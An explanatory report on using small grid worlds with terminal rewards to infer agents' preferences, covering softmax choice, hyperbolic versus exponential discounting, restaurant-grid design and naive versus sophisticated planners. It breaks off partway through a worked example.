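# Toy Grid Worlds with Terminal Rewards in the Study of Preference Inference and Dynamic Inconsistency

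## The problem and the concepts it needs

A grid world is a small map of cells on which a simulated agent moves one step at a time. In the simplest kind, the agent receives a reward only when it reaches one of several goals, each with its own value, and the episode then ends. Researchers use these maps to study preference inference, which means working out what someone wants from what they do. They also study how that inference is affected when a person makes a plan and later drops it without having learned anything new, which economists call dynamic inconsistency or time inconsistency. Whoever builds the map also sets the agent's preferences, so researchers can check whether a method infers them correctly, which is seldom possible with real people.

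The best-known case comes from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016). Alice goes out to eat in a neighbourhood with a vegetarian cafe and two identical branches of a donut store, and she knows where everything is. She takes the shortest route towards the cafe, which runs past one of the donut stores, and when she gets near the store she goes in and eats there. Her walk is a poor one whichever food she prefers. If she prefers the cafe, she should have kept walking, and if she prefers donuts, she should have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started.

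Most people would say she meant to eat at the cafe and gave in on the way. A program can infer this only if it includes a model of an agent who can act against their own intentions.

### States, actions and terminal rewards

Researchers usually model a problem like Alice's as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts. The states are the situations the agent can be in (for Alice, the cell she stands on), and the actions are what she can do there (step up, down, left or right). Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to another. Rewards, which economists call utilities, are numbers that measure how good it is to be in a state or to take an action there. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so it makes no difference how Alice reached her cell.

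Lecture slides from the University of San Francisco add the assumption that a state's utility stays the same for as long as the problem lasts. If a donut has a utility of 10 for Alice when she leaves home, it still has a utility of 10 when she stands at the door of the shop. If she changes her mind on the way, the cause must be something other than a change in the donut's utility.

A terminal state ends the episode, and a terminal reward is what the agent receives on reaching it. A policy specifies an action for every state, including states the agent may never visit. Students usually meet these ideas on a grid four cells wide and three high, with one cell blocked. In a CoCalc notebook's version, the top right-hand cell gives a reward of +1 and the cell below it gives −1. Both end the episode, and every other cell gives −0.04. Moves on this grid sometimes slip sideways, so walking close to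 the −1 cell is risky. In lecture slides on sequential decisions, Lascarides compares the best policies for different step rewards. At −0.04, the best policy is cautious near the −1 cell. With other values, it can be to head straight for an exit, take a risky shortcut, or avoid both exits.

The terminal rewards are the same in all of these cases. An agent's path therefore depends on the step penalties as well as the terminal rewards, and anyone inferring preferences from a path has to make an assumption about those penalties.

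### Noisy choice, and running it backwards

People do not always take the best action, even by their own lights. The standard remedy is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected utility:

C(a; s) ∝ exp(α × EU(s, a))

C(a; s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. EU is expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The number α controls how random the agent's choices are. At α = 0 the agent chooses completely at random, and as α grows it comes closer to always choosing the action with the highest expected utility.

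*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan reproduced in StampyAI's collection of alignment texts, gives the example of Tom, who is choosing between two restaurants. A bad meal is worth −10 to him, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. The Italian restaurant serves these with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, for an expected utility of 3.2. The French one serves them with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, for an expected utility of 5.3. At α = 1 Tom chooses the French restaurant about 89 per cent of the time, and at α = 5 he chooses the Italian about once in 36,000 dinners. Softmax sensibly makes mistakes rarer the more utility they lose. It is also differentiable, which helps with fitting it to data. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob et al., 2024) instead models people as having a limited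 budget for thinking, and reports results as good as or better than those of Boltzmann models in three tasks, including inferring someone's destination from their route.

Preference inference runs the model of choice backwards. Take a list of candidate utility functions U, and give each a prior probability for how plausible it is before anyone has watched the agent. Then apply Bayes' rule:

P(U | actions) ∝ P(actions | U) × P(U)

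The choice model supplies the first factor on the right, which is how likely these actions would be if U were true. The left side is the posterior, the probability of U after seeing the actions.

Suppose a walker stands at a fork, with the cafe to the right and donuts to the left. An observer initially thinks it equally likely that the cafe is worth 2 to the walker and the donut 1, or the reverse. With α = 1, a walker who prefers the cafe turns right with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73, and a walker who prefers donuts turns right with probability 0.27. After one right turn, the observer should be 73 per cent confident that the walker prefers the cafe. A second right turn on another day raises that to 88 per cent. If the walker instead turns left on the second day, the two observations cancel and the observer is back at 50 per cent.

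Similar cancelling happens when an observer watches Alice and assumes that she makes mistakes only through random noise. Her steps towards the cafe count as evidence that she prefers the cafe, and her last turn counts as evidence that she prefers the donut, so the observer has to treat one or the other as a mistake.

### Random and systematic error

An agent who makes random errors of this kind still chooses the better option more often than the worse one, so an observer who keeps watching will eventually infer the preference correctly. But if the errors always go in the same direction, the observer can infer the wrong preference no matter how long they watch.

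In The Smoker, an example in the StampyAI copy of the textbook, Fred smokes every day. He has tried to quit several times and still wants to. He knows what smoking does to his health and, from experience, what the cravings are like. The observer from the fork now watches Fred and considers two possibilities: smoking is worth one unit more to him than abstaining, or one unit less. With α = 1, each day that Fred smokes multiplies the odds that he prefers smoking by e, about 2.7. After ten days the odds are roughly 22,000 to 1. If Fred actually values abstaining more, the observer is almost certain of the wrong answer and grows more certain each further day that Fred smokes.

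The observer cannot explain Fred's smoking by lowering α to make him a very noisy chooser, because a very noisy chooser would smoke on about half of the days and Fred smokes every day. According to the textbook, people who fall short of their own goals usually remain predictable, and a large failure in one part of life does not go with random behaviour in the rest.

According to the textbook, a craving changes what Fred wants rather than what he believes, because beliefs change only in response to observations and a craving is no evidence about the world. This is its argument against another explanation of his behavior, that he briefly believes smoking is a good idea when the craving comes and stops believing it afterwards.

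People who smoke every week also buy nicotine patches and throw their cigarettes away, and an account of what they want has to explain these actions as well as the smoking. This is true even if, as an economist might argue, only Fred's actions reveal his preferences and his talk of quitting doesn't count. Evans and colleagues add that a model could predict the smoking very well and still fail to identify what the smoker values.

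### The plan that reverses

Hyperbolic discounting is the best-known formal account of how someone can want to quit smoking but keep doing it. A discount function d(t) gives the weight an agent places now on a reward t steps away, with d(0) = 1. Under exponential discounting, the weight is γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1, so each extra step of delay reduces the weight by the same fraction. Under hyperbolic discounting, it is 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. This curve drops steeply at short delays and flattens at long ones.

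Evans and colleagues illustrate the hyperbola with money. Let k = 1, with time in days, and offer someone $100 on one day or $110 on the day after. The present value of each sum is the sum multiplied by its weight:

| Days until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110, a day later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 |
| 9 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 5 | 16.67 | 15.71 |
| 0 | 100.00 | 55.00 |

A month ahead, the person would rather wait the extra day for the $110. Nine days ahead, they value the two options equally. After that they prefer the $100, and on the day itself they strongly prefer it. The sums and dates have stayed the same and the person has learned nothing new, so their preference has changed only because the payments are closer.

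With k = 1 the curve is unrealistically steep for money (a sure $100 tomorrow would be worth $50 today), but the reversal also occurs at smaller values of k. For these two sums it occurs 10 − 1/k days before the first payment, which is five days before when k = 0.2. At k = 0.1 or less it never occurs, because the person is patient enough to wait for the $110 even on the day the $100 is due.

Money is also an awkward example because these models concern the timing of pleasures and pains, not of payments, as Ericson and Laibson (2018) stress in *Intertemporal Choice*, a survey of the economics of choice over time. Someone with savings or credit can spend on Friday the money that arrives on Monday. Food eaten on the spot, such as a donut, fits the theory better. In Alice's case, the donut is the smaller, earlier reward, the cafe is the larger, later one, and steps take the place of days. From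 her front door, both are some way off and the cafe looks better. At the door of the donut store, the donut is immediate and the cafe is still some steps away.

### Why exponential discounting is the exception

The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out which discount functions are free of such reversals. His setting was a person who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over a period, draws up the best plan for using it, and is free to reconsider later. The core of the argument fits the two payments just as well. A person compares a reward x that is t steps away with a reward y that is t + 1 steps away. They choose x if x·d(t) is larger than y·d(t + 1), which is to say if x/y is larger than d(t + 1)/d(t). For the ranking to stay the same at every distance, whatever x and y are, that ratio must not depend on t:

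d(t + 1)/d(t) = d(1)/d(0) = γ for every t,

so d(t) = γ·d(t − 1) = γ²·d(t − 2) = … = γ^t.

The requirement is strict, because any variation in the ratio is enough to produce a reversal for some pair of rewards. If the ratio takes different values at two distances, a person will rank rewards x and y one way at one distance and the other way at the other whenever x/y lies between those values. For the hyperbola with k = 1, the ratio is 1/2 on the day itself and 31/32 a month ahead. $100/$110 is about 0.91, which lies between the two, so the person's ranking of $100 and $110 reverses.

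Strotz called exponential discounting the "harmony case", where harmony means only that the person sticks to the plan. Someone with γ = 0.1 is extremely impatient but will never regret a plan as its date approaches. Impatience alone therefore doesn't explain Alice's walk, for any γ below 1. An exponential discounter who makes no random errors and sets out for the cafe will reach it, because each step brings the cafe and the second donut store closer by the same amount and so doesn't change their ranking. One who wants a donut goes to the nearer branch.

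The result holds only if the weight on a future pleasure depends on how far away it is and not on its calendar date, a condition Strotz stated explicitly. His example is champagne on September 26. The weight he gives it need not change as the day approaches if he cares about the day because it is his birthday, but the weight rises if he cares less about it because it is distant. In their slides for *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman state without qualification that any non-exponential discounting implies time inconsistency, but this is true only under Strotz's condition. Ericson and Laibson note that exponential discounting is sufficient for consistent preferences but not necessary. A person who always gives the same set of weights to the same calendar dates has consistent preferences, whatever the shape of those weights.

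Suppose that a promised reward might fall through and that the risk is the same every day, but the person does not know how large it is. Averaging over the possible risks can give weights that follow the curve 1/(1 + t) exactly, so a month ahead this person is indistinguishable from the hyperbolic discounter in the table. By the thirtieth day, the promise has survived a month, which is good evidence that the risk is small. This person's weight on tomorrow is now 31/32, while the hyperbolic discounter's is 1/2. The $110 is therefore worth about $106.60 to this person, who waits for it as planned. The hyperbolic discounter is inconsistent because they restart the same curve every day. In real life, it can be hard to tell from a single choice which of the two people made it. In a grid, the designer can rule out uncertainty about the risk as an explanation by guaranteeing the reward at every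 goal and telling the agent so.

### How the method came together

Strotz also asked what people do about their own inconsistency. He called a person who doesn't notice it a spendthrift, someone who keeps planning to start saving next month or to quit smoking after the weekend. A person who does notice can precommit, which means closing off later choices in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. The alternative is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those that one's later self would not abandon.

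O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) centres on this difference in foresight. They call people naive if they believe their future selves will share their present preferences, and sophisticated if they know exactly what those selves will prefer. They studied both types in a task that a person must do exactly once, using a simpler discount function that gives extra weight to the present and treats all later moments alike. When the unpleasant part comes immediately, as in writing a paper, foresight protects people from repeatedly putting the job off. When the reward comes immediately, foresight can hurt, because sophisticated people expect to give in later anyway, so they see less point in holding out and give in sooner. O'Donoghue and Rabin think real people are partly naive and partly sophisticated. People who sign up for alcohol clinics or Christmas savings clubs must expect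 self-control problems, while many smokers keep predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow.

Inferring someone's utilities from a path, which none of this work set out to do, became a problem in computer science under the name inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from optimal behaviour in an MDP and looked for the reward function. They described the whole set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and gave three algorithms for choosing among them. One of their tests used a grid. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public reimplementation by Shaz-5, describes it as five cells by five, with the agent starting at the lower left, a goal at the upper right that ends the walk, and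 a 30 per cent chance of noise in each move. A grid suits this purpose because the researcher knows the true reward and can compare the recovered one with it.

Psychologists arrived at the same inversion by studying how people attribute goals to others. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed people a figure moving through simple mazes, asked them what its goal was, and compared their answers with the inferences of a Bayesian model in which the figure plans its route sensibly. Their approach, which they called inverse planning, treated departures from the best route as noise, as most work in IRL does.

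By the 2010s, economists had precise models of people who abandon their plans. Computer scientists and psychologists had methods for inferring goals from movement, but these methods did not account for such people. Computer scientists had also begun to build toy worlds for inconsistent planners. *Inconsistent Planning* (Dementiev, Fomin and Ignatiev, 2022) credits Kleinberg and Oren (2014) with a model in which a present-biased agent moves through a graph of tasks. The model takes the agent's goals as known and measures the effect of its inconsistency, mainly as the ratio of the effort its route requires to the least effort any route would have required.

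Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman combined preference inference with models of dynamic inconsistency in 2016. They placed naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters on a grid of restaurants and used Bayes' rule to infer the agent's properties jointly. Each hypothesis specifies the restaurants' utilities, the agent's beliefs about them, how noisily it chooses, and whether it discounts and, if so, how steeply and whether with foresight. The observer no longer has to treat Alice's last turn as noise, because the method assigns a prior and a likelihood both to the hypothesis that she prefers the cafe, discounts steeply and did not foresee the turn, and to the hypothesis that she prefers donuts and chooses badly.

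## Designing the grid and its goals

An observer can learn about an agent's preferences from a step only if the agent could have taken a different one. In a corridor with a single exit, someone who wants a salad and someone who wants a donut walk identically, so even repeated observation can't show which one they want. The map therefore determines which explanations of a walk an observer can tell apart.

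Evans and colleagues also wanted the map to look ordinary. In their slides, they say they aim to show that an observer who ignores biases makes mistakes about preferences even in "simple, uncontrived, everyday scenarios", such as choosing where to eat.

### The restaurant grid

The textbook chapters that StampyAI reproduces represent the neighbourhood as eight rows of symbols that a reader can edit and run. They use *webppl-agents*, a free package for the probabilistic programming language WebPPL. It supplies grids, agents (including some who are unsure of facts about the world) and a function that draws the grid. In the map below, S is the start, # is a wall, DS and DN are Donut South and Donut North, V is the vegetarian place and N is a noodle shop.

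```
y=7    #   #   #   #   V   #
y=6    #   #   #   .   .   .
y=5    #   #   DN  .   #   .
y=4    #   #   #   .   #   .
y=3    #   #   #   .   .   .
y=2    #   #   #   .   #   N
y=1    .   .   .   S   #   #
y=0    DS  #   #   .   #   #
x=     0   1   2   3   4   5
```

Donut South and Donut North are the two stores that the 2016 paper calls D1 and D2. In the textbook's first version, each restaurant has one utility, every step costs 0.1, and the agent does not discount. Counting cells gives these totals:

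| Goal | Steps from S | Utility | Utility less step costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut South | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Donut North | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noodle shop | 5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Vegetarian place, direct | 7 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Vegetarian place, by the right-hand side | 9 | 3 | 2.1 |

With these settings the agent walks directly to the vegetarian place.

The restaurants lie in different directions, so an observer can rule some of them out before the walk is over. A first step to the left leads only to Donut South. A first step up leaves the other three open, and a right turn two cells later makes Donut North an unlikely destination. If all the restaurants were at the far end of one long street, the observer would learn nothing until the last step or two.

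Donut North is directly beside the shortest route to the vegetarian place. From the start, the donut shop is five steps away and the vegetarian place is seven. From the cell outside the shop, the distances are one and three. The gap is two steps from both cells, so an exponential discounter ranks the two restaurants the same way throughout, but a hyperbolic discounter may reverse its ranking. An observer therefore knows which cell to watch for a change of plan. If the shop were at the end of a long side street, the agent would never be close to it while still on course for the vegetarian place, so a change of plan would be much less likely.

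If Donut North were the only branch, walking there would be the shortest way to a donut, and an observer would reasonably conclude that the agent had wanted one from the start. Donut South counts against that explanation because it is nearer. This reasoning assumes that the two branches are equally good and that the agent knows Donut South is open. When Evans and colleagues dropped both assumptions in an experiment, some people suggested that the agent preferred Donut North or didn't know about Donut South.

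It also assumes that the agent cares about a one-step difference in distance. Each step reduces the total reward by 0.1, so a donut lover who goes to the farther branch ends up only 0.1 worse off. Under softmax choice between the two branches with α = 10, this agent would still choose the farther one 27 per cent of the time. At α = 50, the figure falls below 1 per cent. A designer who expects noisy agents should put the duplicate several steps nearer.

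A second route to the vegetarian place, on the right-hand side of the map, is two steps longer than the direct one but does not pass Donut North. An agent who isn't worried about temptation has no reason to use it. Evans and colleagues note that without this route, an agent who foresees the temptation would either go directly to the nearer donut store or, if it valued the vegetarian food enough, walk past Donut North, correctly expecting to resist. But a donut lover would also go to the nearer store, and a consistent agent who prefers vegetarian food would also walk past Donut North. An observer could not detect foresight from either walk, so the map has to include the detour.

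The noodle shop, one step off the right-hand route, allows another explanation of the detour. If the shop is closed and the agent doesn't know, an agent who wants noodles will turn right at the fork, find the shop shut, and continue to the vegetarian place. This is the same nine-step walk that an agent avoiding donuts would take. To include this possibility, the designer has to record in the state whether the shop is open and give the agent a belief about it. The problem then becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent is uncertain about part of the state. A designer who wants the detour to count as evidence of foresight should keep the noodle shop open and make sure the agent knows it is open, or move the shop to another street.

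### Step costs and slips

A step cost gives an agent that does not discount a reason to take the shorter route. Without one, the agent is indifferent between the seven-step and nine-step routes. The step cost can also determine which restaurant the agent chooses. An exercise in the textbook asks readers to change the utilities so that the agent goes to Donut South, and one solution changes only the step cost. With the restaurant utilities in the table, the agent goes to the vegetarian place if the step cost is below 0.5, to the noodle shop if it is between 0.5 and 1, and to Donut South if it is above 1. An observer who assumes the wrong step cost can therefore infer the wrong food preferences.

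DeNero and Klein's *gridworld.py*, widely used teaching code from UC Berkeley, sets the step reward to 0 and the noise in the agent's moves to 0.2 by default. This noise affects where a move takes the agent, whereas softmax noise affects which move the agent chooses. A rational agent allows for slips when it plans, as the textbook shows with a hiking problem. Alice is walking to one of two peaks, which have utilities of 10 and 1 for her, and the short route runs along the top of a steep hill. Falling down the hill has a utility of −10 and ends the hike. If her moves always succeed, she takes the short route. If each move has a 10 per cent chance of sending her sideways, she first goes up, away from the hill, and takes a route to the better peak that is four steps longer.

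She is right to prefer the longer way. The short way has four steps along the edge, and if half of all slips go downhill, she falls on about 19 per cent of hikes. A fall leaves her 20 worse off than reaching the better peak, so the risk lowers her expected reward by about 3.7, while the four extra steps of the longer way lower it by 0.4.

Alice takes the long way here for reasons unrelated to temptation. Moves on the restaurant grid always succeed, because slips would make detours there ambiguous too. With slips, an agent heading for the vegetarian place would stumble into Donut North about once in twenty walks. A careful agent might take the right-hand route to avoid that accident, and an observer could mistake this for foresight about temptation.

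The one use of slips is to show an observer more of an agent's policy by carrying the agent into cells it would not have chosen to enter. The textbook also shows this more directly, by starting Alice one cell further along the risky path and observing what she does.

### Two utilities for one meal

For hyperbolic discounters, the textbook gives each restaurant two utilities. The agent receives the immediate utility, which represents how good the food tastes, on entering the restaurant. One step later it receives the delayed utility, which represents how good the agent feels after eating, and the episode ends. Evans and colleagues use the same split in their paper to represent options that are especially tempting when the agent can get them soon.

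The split matters more on this map than it might seem. Suppose that each meal has a single utility, that steps are free, and that the vegetarian meal is worth R donuts. An agent at the door of Donut North is one step from a donut and three from the vegetarian place, so it gives in if

R < (1 + 3k)/(1 + k).

An agent who foresees this can turn right at the fork, where the vegetarian place is seven steps away by the detour and Donut North is three steps away. The detour is worth taking only if

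R > (1 + 7k)/(1 + 3k).

At k = 1 both limits equal 2, so no value of R satisfies both conditions. Both can be met only if k is greater than 1, which means that one step of delay removes more than half of a reward's value. Even at k = 2, R has to lie between 2.14 and 2.33. With single utilities, then, the same preferences can produce both the walk to Donut North and the detour only if the agent is very impatient and R falls within a narrow range.

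With two utilities, k = 1 is enough. Let a donut give 6 on arrival and −4 one step later, and let the vegetarian meal give 0 and then 7. These numbers are for illustration and do not come from the textbook. The discounted values are:

| Where the agent stands | Donut | Vegetarian meal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.53 (Donut South, 4 steps) | 0.78 (direct, 7 steps) |
| Fork, two cells up | 0.70 (Donut North, 3 steps) | 0.78 (detour, 7 steps) |
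| Door of Donut North | 1.67 (1 step) | 1.40 (3 steps) |

The vegetarian meal has a total reward of 7 and the donut has a total of 2, yet the agent chooses the donut at the door. From a distance, the agent discounts the donut's good taste and the bad feeling afterwards almost equally, so they largely cancel. At the door, the taste is one step away and the bad feeling is two, so the taste counts for much more.

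Splitting a meal's utility into immediate and delayed parts makes no difference to an exponential discounter. A meal n steps away, with immediate utility i and delayed utility l one step later, is worth γⁿi + γⁿ⁺¹l = γⁿ(i + γl), the same as a single utility of i + γl at that distance. A designer can therefore use split meals for every agent in a comparison without changing how the time-consistent agents behave.

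The observer now has to infer six utilities instead of three for the three kinds of food, and may also have to infer k and the step cost. In a textbook exercise, readers get the two walks and have to find one setting of all these numbers that produces both.

### What terminal rewards simplify

The restaurant grid has twenty open cells. If each cell could have its own reward, an observer would have to infer twenty numbers from a walk of four to nine steps. Assigning one utility to each kind of food and the same penalty to every step reduces this to four numbers.

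Terminal rewards also keep the totals finite, which is especially important for hyperbolic discounters. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 who receives 1 at every step forever values the whole stream at 10. For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, the same stream is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. It passes 5 at the 83rd step and 10 at the 12,367th. A stream of 2s is also worth an infinite amount, so the agent has no basis for preferring it to the stream of 1s. The textbook gives exponential discounting as the standard solution, but researchers who want to study hyperbolic discounting can't use it. A single terminal reward u that is t steps away is worth u/(1 + kt), which is always finite.

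Each episode that reaches a restaurant also has one clear outcome, so the observer never has to interpret a case where someone eats half a donut and then leaves for the cafe.

Real meals differ from this because people eat again the next day, and what they want depends on what they have already eaten. In one experiment by Evans and colleagues, participants saw an agent go efficiently to the vegetarian cafe twice and then end up at the donut store. One explanation they considered was that the agent wanted variety. The model cannot represent this, because a donut has the same utility whatever the agent ate before. Habit is even harder to represent, because each of Fred's cigarettes may strengthen his craving for the next, but the episode ends with the first.

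A designer can restore these effects by adding variables to the state, such as a count of the donuts eaten this week. Each added variable multiplies the number of states, and the designer must also specify how it changes the agent's utilities.

Terminal rewards also leave out anything the agent enjoys on the way. Another explanation for the detour in the same experiment was that the agent wanted a long walk. Replacing the step cost with a small reward for each step would represent a liking for walking in general, but not for a particular street.

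A single episode also leaves out what the agent could do with its time afterwards. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* analyses agents who maximise their reward per unit of time, and derives for them a discounting function with hyperbolic and linear components. A hyperbola can arise in a simple case where a reward r takes t steps to reach and τ more steps pass before the next search begins. The agent then earns r/(τ + t) per step, which is proportional to 1/(1 + kt) with k = 1/τ. At the start of a walk, this agent would value meals as a hyperbolic discounter does, but it need never abandon a plan.

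### A time limit in the state

If an agent can move freely, its walk may never end. An agent that does not discount and pays no step cost loses nothing by circling the block before going to a restaurant, and a very noisy agent may circle it by accident. On a map with no time limit, loops can also keep planning from finishing. The textbook's agents calculate the value of an action from the actions they expect to take later, and the calculation stops only when they reach a restaurant or run out of time.

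The solution is to make the time left part of the state. Each state is then a cell and the number of time units left, and every move lowers that number by one. If the agent starts at (3, 4) with eight units left, walks up one cell and comes back, it is at (3, 4) with six left, which is a different state. Since the agent can never return to an earlier state, every walk ends.

The state also has to include the time left because the best action depends on it. An agent outside Donut North with time for only one more move can get a donut but cannot reach the vegetarian place, while with time for three moves it can reach either. If the state were only the cell, a policy that assigns one action to each state could not have the agent act differently in the same cell at different times. The teaching code in *MDP* stops each simulated episode after 100 steps by default to keep it from running forever,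 but the agent doesn't plan for the cut-off because its policy depends only on its cell.

Adding the time left to the state makes the problem larger but still manageable. Twenty cells and eleven possible clock values give at most 220 states, while eleven moves in four directions give more than four million sequences. The textbook's programs use memoization, storing the result for each state the first time they compute it, so they don't have to go through all the sequences.

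Designers need to choose the time limit carefully, because a short limit can make a route impossible to complete. The textbook's first version of the restaurant problem allows nine units of time, counting the one spent at the start. This is enough for the seven-step route to the vegetarian place but not for the nine-step detour. The version for hyperbolic discounters allows eleven, which is just enough for the detour and both stages of the meal. Under the nine-unit limit, an agent who foresaw the temptation could not have avoided it by taking the detour.

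The later version also forbids the agent from moving straight back to the cell it just left, so the state includes the previous cell as well. The rule makes walks tidier but leaves fewer choices to learn from. On the five-step walk to Donut North, the agent has an alternative only at the start, at the fork and at the shop's door.

A task without a grid can use the same kind of clock. In the textbook's procrastination task, an agent decides each day whether to work or wait, and its state includes the time left before a deadline. The state also includes the number of days spent waiting, because each one reduces the eventual reward.

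### The running example

This report uses its own grid for its numerical examples. The grid keeps the tempting shop, the nearer duplicate and the detour, but omits the noodle shop. S is the start at (0, 0), C is the cafe at (0, 8), and the two identical donut shops are D1 at (−4, 0) and D2 at (−1, 4). The vertical bars mark a wall between the corridor and the column to its right, so the two connect only at the bottom and the top.

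```
y=8    #   #   #   #   C   .
y=7    #   #   #   #   . | .
y=6    #   #   #   #   . | .
y=5    #   #   #   #   . | .
y=4    #   #   #   D2  . | .
y=3    #   #   #   #   . | .
y=2    #   #   #   #   . | .
y=1    #   #   #   #   . | .
y=0    D1  .   .   .   S   .
x=    -4  -3  -2  -1   0   1
```

| Steps from | D1 | D2 | Cafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (0, 0) | 4 | 5 | 8 by the corridor, 10 by the detour |
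| Corridor outside D2 (0, 4) | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Halfway up the detour (1, 4) | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The cells (0, 4) and (1, 4) are next to each other, but because of the wall, D2 is one step from (0, 4) and ten steps from (1, 4). An agent on the detour gets farther from D2 with every step up.

Each shop ends the episode with a single reward, which is the same at D1 and D2. All the shops are open, the agent knows the map, and moves always work as intended. The state includes a limit of ten moves, which leaves room for the detour, and an agent who runs out of moves gets nothing. Steps carry no penalty, so an agent who discounts prefers the corridor to the detour only because it is quicker. An agent who doesn't discount would be indifferent between them, so a designer who wanted to include such an agent would need to add a small penalty for each step.

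The distances are chosen so that a hyperbolic discounter can reverse its plan. Let the cafe again be worth R donuts, and let k = 1. From the start, the agent prefers the cafe to D1 if R is above 9/5, or 1.8. From the corridor outside D2, it prefers the donut to the cafe if R is below 5/2, or 2.5. It can therefore set out for the cafe and stop at D2 instead if R lies between 1.8 and 2.5. If D2 were two cells further up, the second limit would fall to 1.5. Any agent that would choose D2 from the corridor would then have gone to D1 from the start, so no agent would reverse its plan.

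The detour's length is similarly constrained. The detour beats D1 if R is above 11/5, or 2.2, so for values between 2.2 and 2.5 the agent is open to temptation and has enough reason to take the detour to avoid it. A detour two steps longer would need R to be above 2.6, so no agent with k = 1 that was open to temptation would take it. Single rewards are enough on this map at any k above 0.5, including k = 1, because D2 is four steps short of the cafe, compared with three on the textbook's map.

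### Checking the design

The simplest way to find a fault in a grid is to put every candidate agent on it and check whether any two take the same path. On the running grid, the one pair that does is a resolute hyperbolic discounter and an exponential discounter who both prefer the cafe at the start. A resolute agent carries out the plan that was best at the start, whatever it comes to prefer later, so both agents walk up the corridor and eat at the cafe. Watching more walks from (0, 0) will not distinguish them, but starting a new walk outside D2 will if R is 2.3 and k is 1. The resolute agent then goes in for a donut, because that is the best plan from its new starting point, while the exponential discounter still goes to the cafe.

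Varying the starting cell also helps an observer see more of the map. econirl's *Gridworld navigation*, a test problem for inverse reinforcement learning methods, starts every walk in the same corner with a single goal. The agents rarely or never visit cells off the usual path, so methods that estimate choices separately for each cell have too little data there.

A designer can use the following checklist before anyone observes a real walk:

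1. List every kind of agent that the observer will consider, with the range of utilities and discount rates for each, and simulate all of them.
2. Compare the paths without noise. If two kinds of agent always walk the same path, redesign the grid by moving a shop, adding a route or changing the start.
3. Check how wide a range of utilities produces each path. If only R between 2.2 and 2.5 leads to the detour, few simulated agents will take it.
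4. Add softmax noise and check that the paths still differ often enough to notice, especially where two options are only one step apart.
5. Look for ordinary reasons to take each revealing path, such as a closed shop, a risk of slipping or a liking for walks. Remove them from the grid or add them to the list of hypotheses.
6. Make sure that the time limit leaves room for the longest route that matters.
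7. After any change, run all the simulations again, because moving one shop can make two other agents' paths identical.

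## Programming agents whose plans change

Hyperbolic discounters are harder to program than exponential ones because their preferences may change as they move. The value of walking up the corridor depends on what the agent will do outside D2, so the agent has to predict its own later choice. Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they make that prediction.

### A counter for delay

A program for an exponential discounter can store one value for each state. That value is the state's reward plus γ times the value of the next state, a rule called the Bellman recursion. The rule works because each step of delay reduces a reward by the same factor, γ.

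Under the hyperbola, the discount factor between neighboring cells depends on how far away the reward is, so no single factor turns the next cell's value into this cell's value. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) describes exponential discounting as the combination of two independent properties: the weight depends only on the length of the delay, which is Strotz's condition, and weights multiply, so the weight for two steps is the square of the weight for one. The hyperbola has only the first property, since its weight is 1/2 for one step and 1/3, rather than 1/4, for two.

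Evans and colleagues solve the problem by adding a counter, d, which records how far in the future an imagined action would take place:

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α × EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The first line is softmax choice, as before. In the second line, U(s, a) is the utility of taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, a′ is the action the agent expects to take there, and E averages over both. The value of d is 0 when the agent really acts and increases by 1 with each step it imagines.

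On the grid in the running example, U is zero everywhere except inside a shop. An agent outside D2 that imagines stepping in assigns 0 to the step itself, at d = 0, and 10/(1 + 1) = 5 to a donut worth 10, at d = 1. In general, a reward t steps away is worth its utility divided by 1 + kt. All the distances in the grid's design are based on this rule.

The expected utility of a step depends on what the agent will do next, which in turn depends on the expected utilities of its next options. In WebPPL, Evans and colleagues write this as two short functions that call each other until the walk ends.

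### One argument apart

The recursion leaves open where a′, the agent's next action, comes from. Evans and colleagues get both kinds of agent by changing one argument in the line that predicts it:

```
naive:           nextAction = sample(agent(nextState, delay + 1))
sophisticated:   nextAction = sample(agent(nextState, 0))
```

The naive agent predicts that its later self will still weigh rewards by their delay from the present. The sophisticated agent predicts that its later self will restart the delay from 0. This prediction is correct, because the program sets the delay, d, to 0 whenever the agent acts.

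The sophisticated agent uses the counter in two ways that a programmer can easily confuse. It predicts its later choice at delay 0, but it values the result of that choice at delay d + 1, because it is deciding now and the result comes later.

Let the donut be worth 10 and the cafe V = 24, with k = 1 and no noise. From the start, the options have these values:

| Destination | Steps | Value at the start |
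|---|---|---|
| D1 | 4 | 10/5 = 2.00 |
| D2 | 5 | 10/6 = 1.67 |
| Cafe by the corridor | 8 | 24/9 = 2.67 |
| Cafe by the detour | 10 | 24/11 = 2.18 |

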